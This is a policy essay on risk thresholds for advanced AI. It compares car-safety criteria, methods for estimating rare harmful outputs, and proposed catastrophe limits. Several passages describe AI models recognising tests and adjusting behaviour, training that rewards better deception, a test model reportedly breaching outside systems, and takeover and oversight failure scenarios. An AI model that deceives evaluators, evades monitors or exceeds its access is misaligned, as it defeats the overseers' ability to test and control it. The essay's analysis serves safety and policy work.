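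"Imminent" is a poor test for rare disasters. Suppose officials believe a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, but the chance of it happening in the next month is only about 1 in 1,200, so a judge could reasonably decide it isn't imminent. California's DMV also called Waymo's cars an imminent hazard, but it could bar them from freeways on its own authority, and it had watched them make the same mistake for months. British safety law requires a company to show that it has done enough, and the leaked bill would also reverse that burden of proof.

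## Which way of setting the bar suits advanced AI?

Companies and lawmakers have not set a maximum acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe. Many harms from AI don't need such a limit because they can be undone. When an AI agent pays the wrong bill, for example, someone can usually get the money back. But nobody could undo the harm if an AI permanently escaped human control or helped a terrorist start a pandemic. The criteria developed for driverless cars work well for reversible mistakes but poorly for these catastrophes.

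### Mistakes that people can put right

Suppose a company's bookkeepers pay the wrong amount once in 2,000 bills, and an AI agent does so once in 10,000. A demand for zero failures would leave the job with the bookkeepers, who make five times as many mistakes. A positive risk balance would let the agent take over. ALARP would require more, such as a cheap second program that catches half of the agent's mistakes. A fixed limit of one mistake in 5,000 would be the easiest to check. By the rule of three, 15,000 bills without a mistake would be enough to show that the agent meets the limit, but even this agent has only a 22% chance of processing that many without one. The company should therefore plan a longer test that allows a few mistakes.

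The same approach works for bad advice, as long as people notice the mistakes in time. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. A wrong payment is evident when the supplier complains. An agent that damages a company's backups causes no visible trouble until the company needs them, and by then the loss may be permanent. A regulator should therefore ask how quickly somebody would discover a mistake, as well as how often the agent makes one.

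### Three million tests

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3 million typical requests and it never gives dangerous advice. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous. At a billion requests a day, the chatbot could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The table shows what stronger claims would require if each test cost one cent.

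| Claim, at a billion requests a day | Tests without a failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 failures a day on average | 3 million | $30,000 |
| Fewer than one a day | 3 billion | $30 million |
| Fewer than one a year | 1.1 trillion | $11 billion |

Someone also has to judge the answers. If an automated judge misses half of the dangerous ones, the developer needs twice as many tests.

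Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how harmful they are. It is a very good record if they are poor suggestions for removing a wine stain, but a terrible one if they are working instructions for a nerve agent.

Researchers have found ways to estimate how often such rare failures occur from smaller tests. Evaluators usually ask a model each question only once, which misses many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

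| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears to refuse almost every request when each is tried once, but within 10,000 tries it gives at least one harmful answer to three quarters of them.

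Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which engineers also use to simulate rare dangers in traffic. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then gave each answer less weight according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

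In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, addressed the larger problem of predicting the worst request among many that nobody has tried yet. They generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer. They then extrapolated from the ten most successful requests in a small test to a larger number of requests. This works because the highest probabilities tend to rise along a predictable curve as the number of requests grows.

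Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all misuse tests of this kind, the forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

That is useful for a developer who wants to find problems before release, but it falls far short of a billion requests a day. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A year of use at that rate would involve more than 100,000 times as many requests as 3 million tests. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of request as the testers, but an attacker who fails will try something different.

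A newer paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), deals with even rarer failures, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps, so three steps that each happen once in 1,000 times give a probability of one in a billion. Regulators may eventually be able to set a numerical limit for dangerous answers and check whether models meet it. But the methods estimate only how often a model produces a certain kind of text, not how often that text leads to an attack.

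### What cars have that advanced AI lacks

We cannot count failures over a series of trials when the catastrophe can happen only once. A billion harmless conversations with copies of one model are closer to a single unfinished test of whether it would seize power than to a billion independent tests, because all the copies have the same training and would probably make the same decision.

There is no human benchmark for an AI takeover either, and the harm would not be limited as it is in a car crash. When a robotaxi kills someone, hospitals and courts still work, engineers can find out what went wrong, and regulators can order a recall, which nobody could do after a successful takeover. Smaller incidents can give some warning, as when an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during a test and the company paused its largest training run. But developers can lose that warning if they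 train a model to pass the tests that revealed the problem. The MIRI essay points out that such training also rewards better deception, so it can hide failures that were evident before.

In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI models sometimes recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A car on a test track cannot do this. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls such testing largely circular, because the results mean something only if the model is not both able and inclined to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish.

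Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would take over if it could. If a safe model and a deceptive one would both pass every test, then after 3 million clean tests the chance is still 5%.

Large-scale testing can still catch a deceptive model that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. Even if the model recognised 99% of tests, it would misbehave in 30,000 out of 3 million. But testing can't catch a model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance to succeed, because testers can't safely give it one.

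### Must the risk be zero?

Some people conclude that nobody should build such a system while any risk remains. The best-known opponents of building superintelligence include Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that people could not control it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument for requiring zero risk has three premises.

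The first is that a failure would be final. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but after a failure of advanced AI, either nobody would be left to investigate or the survivors would lack the power to act on what they found.

The second is that the danger returns with every new system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and his students, gives the mathematics. Let p be the chance of permanently losing control each time people rely on weaker AIs to oversee a stronger one, and let this happen every τ years. The chance of still being in control after t years is

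(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each new system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and one arrives every six months, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to one half after about 34 years. If each has a 10% chance, it takes a little over three years. Any fixed risk above zero makes disaster almost certain if people take it often enough.

The third premise is that nobody can show that the risk is low. Häggström notes that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a deceptive model makes even those tests unreliable. According to the MIRI essay, companies in mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence.

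The premise about repeated danger is the easiest to attack, because it assumes that p stays the same. If the first system carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%, however many are built. An optimist would add that safer AIs could help make the next ones safer. But the results in Tegmark's paper give little support for this. In its simulated games, when the overseen AI was rated 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style scale, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time. The highest figure came from debates, where a judge picking winners at random would have been right 50% of the time. These games are too simple to give a real value for p, but they are a reason not to assume that it will fall.

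The premise that failure would be final is plausible for an AI takeover, but not for every disaster that might come before one. If an AI caused a large blackout and was then stopped, the harm would be terrible, but people might still heed the warning and act on it.

The bigger problem is that nobody can reach or prove zero risk for AI, just as nobody can for cars. Häggström considers a risk of 1 in 10³⁰ (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) not worth worrying about. He thinks the chance that crossing a street starts a chain of events ending in global catastrophe is higher than that. Refusing to build superintelligence doesn't bring the risk to zero either, because somebody may build it secretly, and without it humanity would still face pandemics and nuclear war.

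The MIRI essay accepts this. Its author starts from a 5% to 10% chance of extinction, the median in a 2023 survey of AI experts. An international ban might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in research might reduce it by another factor of 10. In the best case, the remaining risk would be 1 in 20,000, which the author considers still too high but far better than the present risk.

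So the case for stopping holds even if we accept some risk, as long as the actual risk is well above a very low limit and the developer can't show otherwise.

### Where to put the limit

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has proposed such a limit. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes his reasoning. If the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That factor fits a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. If most of the danger falls within the next ten years, the factor is about ten times larger.

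In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Russell reached 1 in 100 million a year by a different argument. He said people need confidence that the risk is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

The asteroid comparison is the better argument, because the standard for meltdowns varies so much. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from many fields. The United States limit for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point, while the French and Russian limits for a large release of radiation are 1 in 10 million. The paper also gives American limits for sudden, extensive building collapse, excluding earthquakes and other extraordinary events. These are about 1 in 10 million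 a year for a hospital and 1 in 1.4 million for an ordinary building. Engineers evidently set stricter limits where more people could die, but none of these limits was meant for risks that could kill everyone.

Tegmark wants companies themselves to calculate the chance of losing control of their AI. He calls it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some physicists on the project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Compton is supposed to have set a limit on that risk, but accounts of the number differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than one in three million, but as the calculated risk rather than a limit set beforehand. Tegmark's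 paper gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest, so Compton's number is a poor precedent for any particular limit.

The better precedent is that the physicists did a calculation at all, which they could do because they understood nuclear reactions. Even so, as Häggström points out, they concluded in a later published report that further work was "highly desirable".

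PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes Tegmark saying it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". He puts the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. No one has a theory of AI that would support such a number as well as physics supported Compton's estimate for the atmosphere.

British safety law offers another starting point. A regulator could take HSE's limit for one industrial site, a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more, and extend it in inverse proportion to the number of deaths:

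1/5,000 × 50/N = 0.01/N

| Deaths, N | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

The limit for the death of everyone is roughly one in a trillion. Parts of the guideline for American dams in Zamalloa-Chion's collection use the same inverse proportion. The steeper Dutch line for chemical sites would put the limit at about 1 in 10²⁰.

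Neither figure deserves much weight. The calculation extends a political judgement about a few industrial plants to an accident 160 million times as deadly. The result is also thousands of times lower than the background risk that Russell considers reasonable. A country that spent heavily on lowering the AI risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would be neglecting the larger risk from asteroids.

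The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a far higher risk. According to Häggström, Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that humanity faces many other threats, and AI might save us from them.

The table compares the limits by the average number of deaths they allow in a world of 8 billion people.

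| Limit | Chance of killing everyone | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, in total | 2% | 160 million |
| Compton as Nautilus tells it, for one test | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Russell, per year | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| HSE's limit extended, per year | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

Averages of this kind are disputable when the probability is tiny and the harm enormous. Häggström says that an average of 8,000 deaths from a one-in-a-million risk should weigh heavily in a decision, but he doesn't think the calculation can settle it alone. He also warns against applying Aaronson's 2% to each new model. If every release carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

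### What use is a limit that nobody can measure?

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

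These are one expert's judgements, and others disagree strongly. Tegmark's paper contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the likely outcome if people build superintelligence, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is negligible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Setting a limit of 1 in 100 million may therefore seem pointless.

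But a regulator can sometimes tell that a risk exceeds a limit without knowing how large it is. Suppose an official thinks there is only one chance in 100,000 that Christiano's 10% is right, and that only one takeover in ten would kill everyone. The risk from this possibility alone is

1/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million

a year, ten times Russell's limit. To get below the limit, the official would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that Christiano is wrong. Nobody's opinion about a new technology deserves that much confidence. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar point in its title: the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need before they take a risk seriously (*Big bang, low bar* (2023) offers this as a slogan for policymakers).

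The same arithmetic weakens a developer's claim to have met the limit. If one safety analysis in 100 contains a serious error, and a system with a faulty analysis has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, even if the analysis gives a lower figure. To get the risk much lower, a developer would have to understand why the system behaves as it does well enough for outsiders to find any mistake in the reasoning.

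A very low limit is therefore more useful for stopping a project than for approving one. Using it to approve projects would encourage companies to invent numbers. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally shared this worry. Zamalloa-Chion, who favours caution, says he doesn't want AI companies to produce "clever arguments" for a probability of one in 10 billion.

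A limit also makes companies' choices easier to see. The MIRI essay says its author knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safety measures. A company that had to compare its estimate with a public limit would need to explain why the estimate is so low or why it is going ahead anyway.

### A combined criterion

The most defensible approach uses different criteria for different harms. Russell has similarly asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence (NDTV).

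For reversible harms, regulators can use failure rates, as they do for cars. They can compare an AI agent with people who do the same job, allow a small release first, and expand it if the agent's record is good.

Few AI systems could cause a catastrophe, so a capability threshold can identify those that need stricter treatment. Before proceeding with a model that crosses the threshold, a developer would have to present a safety case showing that the risk is below a ceiling set by the government. The developer would also have to reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable. A developer who couldn't make the safety case could not proceed, even if the regulator hadn't proved that the model was dangerous.

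Governments treat nuclear power, aircraft and medicines this way, as Russell told US senators in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement for AI and suggested starting with a few unacceptable kinds of behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to prove that their systems won't do these things, and the government would remove any system that did. He added that meeting these conditions would be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

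A safety case for a very capable model could rest on several arguments: that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it tries, and the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, the combined risk is 1 in a million. But multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and a model that has fooled its makers about its intentions may well fool the monitoring system too. If the safeguards fail in 1 out of 10 cases where the model tries, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000.

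The ALARP duty would be surprisingly demanding. A precaution that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, worth £8 billion at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £80 billion on it. It would also have to accept a month's delay costing £1 billion if that lowered the risk by 1 in 80 million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a regulator would have to require the precautions experts consider effective, regardless of cost.

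People who want AI development to stop will object that this approach still lets developers talk the regulator into approving an unsafe model. A company has more money and knows its model better than the officials who read its safety case, and they may trust a long document full of probabilities more than they should. This is a strong objection, so independent experts should have full access to the model and a duty to look for mistakes, and an unexplained gap in the argument should count against approval.

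Häggström also raises the problem of consent. He compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that giving all 8 billion people a veto would stop technological progress, and wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a space mission, according to the MIRI essay, but astronauts volunteer. A risk ceiling set by an elected government isn't individual consent, but it is much closer to it than a decision by a company's leadership.

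People who want to move faster will object that a ceiling on risk ignores AI's potential benefits. Koessler and colleagues list how to weigh harms against benefits among the choices that anyone setting a risk threshold must make. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. That is the same expected number as a 0.75% chance of killing 8 billion people. By this reckoning, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year, a reduction of about 0.01 points is enough.

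The calculation counts only people alive today and treats all deaths as equal, but it shows that benefits matter. Suppose the risk had fallen to 0.1% and more research could remove only half of it each year. Waiting another year would save 4 million lives on average but, in the optimistic case, lead to 60 million deaths. Russell's limit would still require waiting. A ceiling is meant to protect people regardless of the benefits to others, but if everyone would gain and share the risk, the public might reasonably choose a higher ceiling than 1 in 100 million.

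At present this disagreement makes little practical difference to anyone who finds Christiano's estimate even roughly believable. If the risk over the next year is near 10%, a delay that removed a tenth of it would be worthwhile even if AI could end all disease. Someone who shares LeCun's view will reach the opposite conclusion, because they think there is hardly any risk for a delay to remove. The dispute is then mainly about how large the risk is and who has to provide the evidence. A developer can run experiments on its own model that a member of the public can't, which is a good reason to make the developer provide it.

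A delay may also fail to keep dangerous AI out of use. Christiano told Patel that if companies built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or the techniques behind it. A ceiling could therefore leave the most dangerous systems to those who ignore it. Christiano wants companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. The ceiling would have to apply before a company trains such a model, because a trained model can be stolen before it is released.
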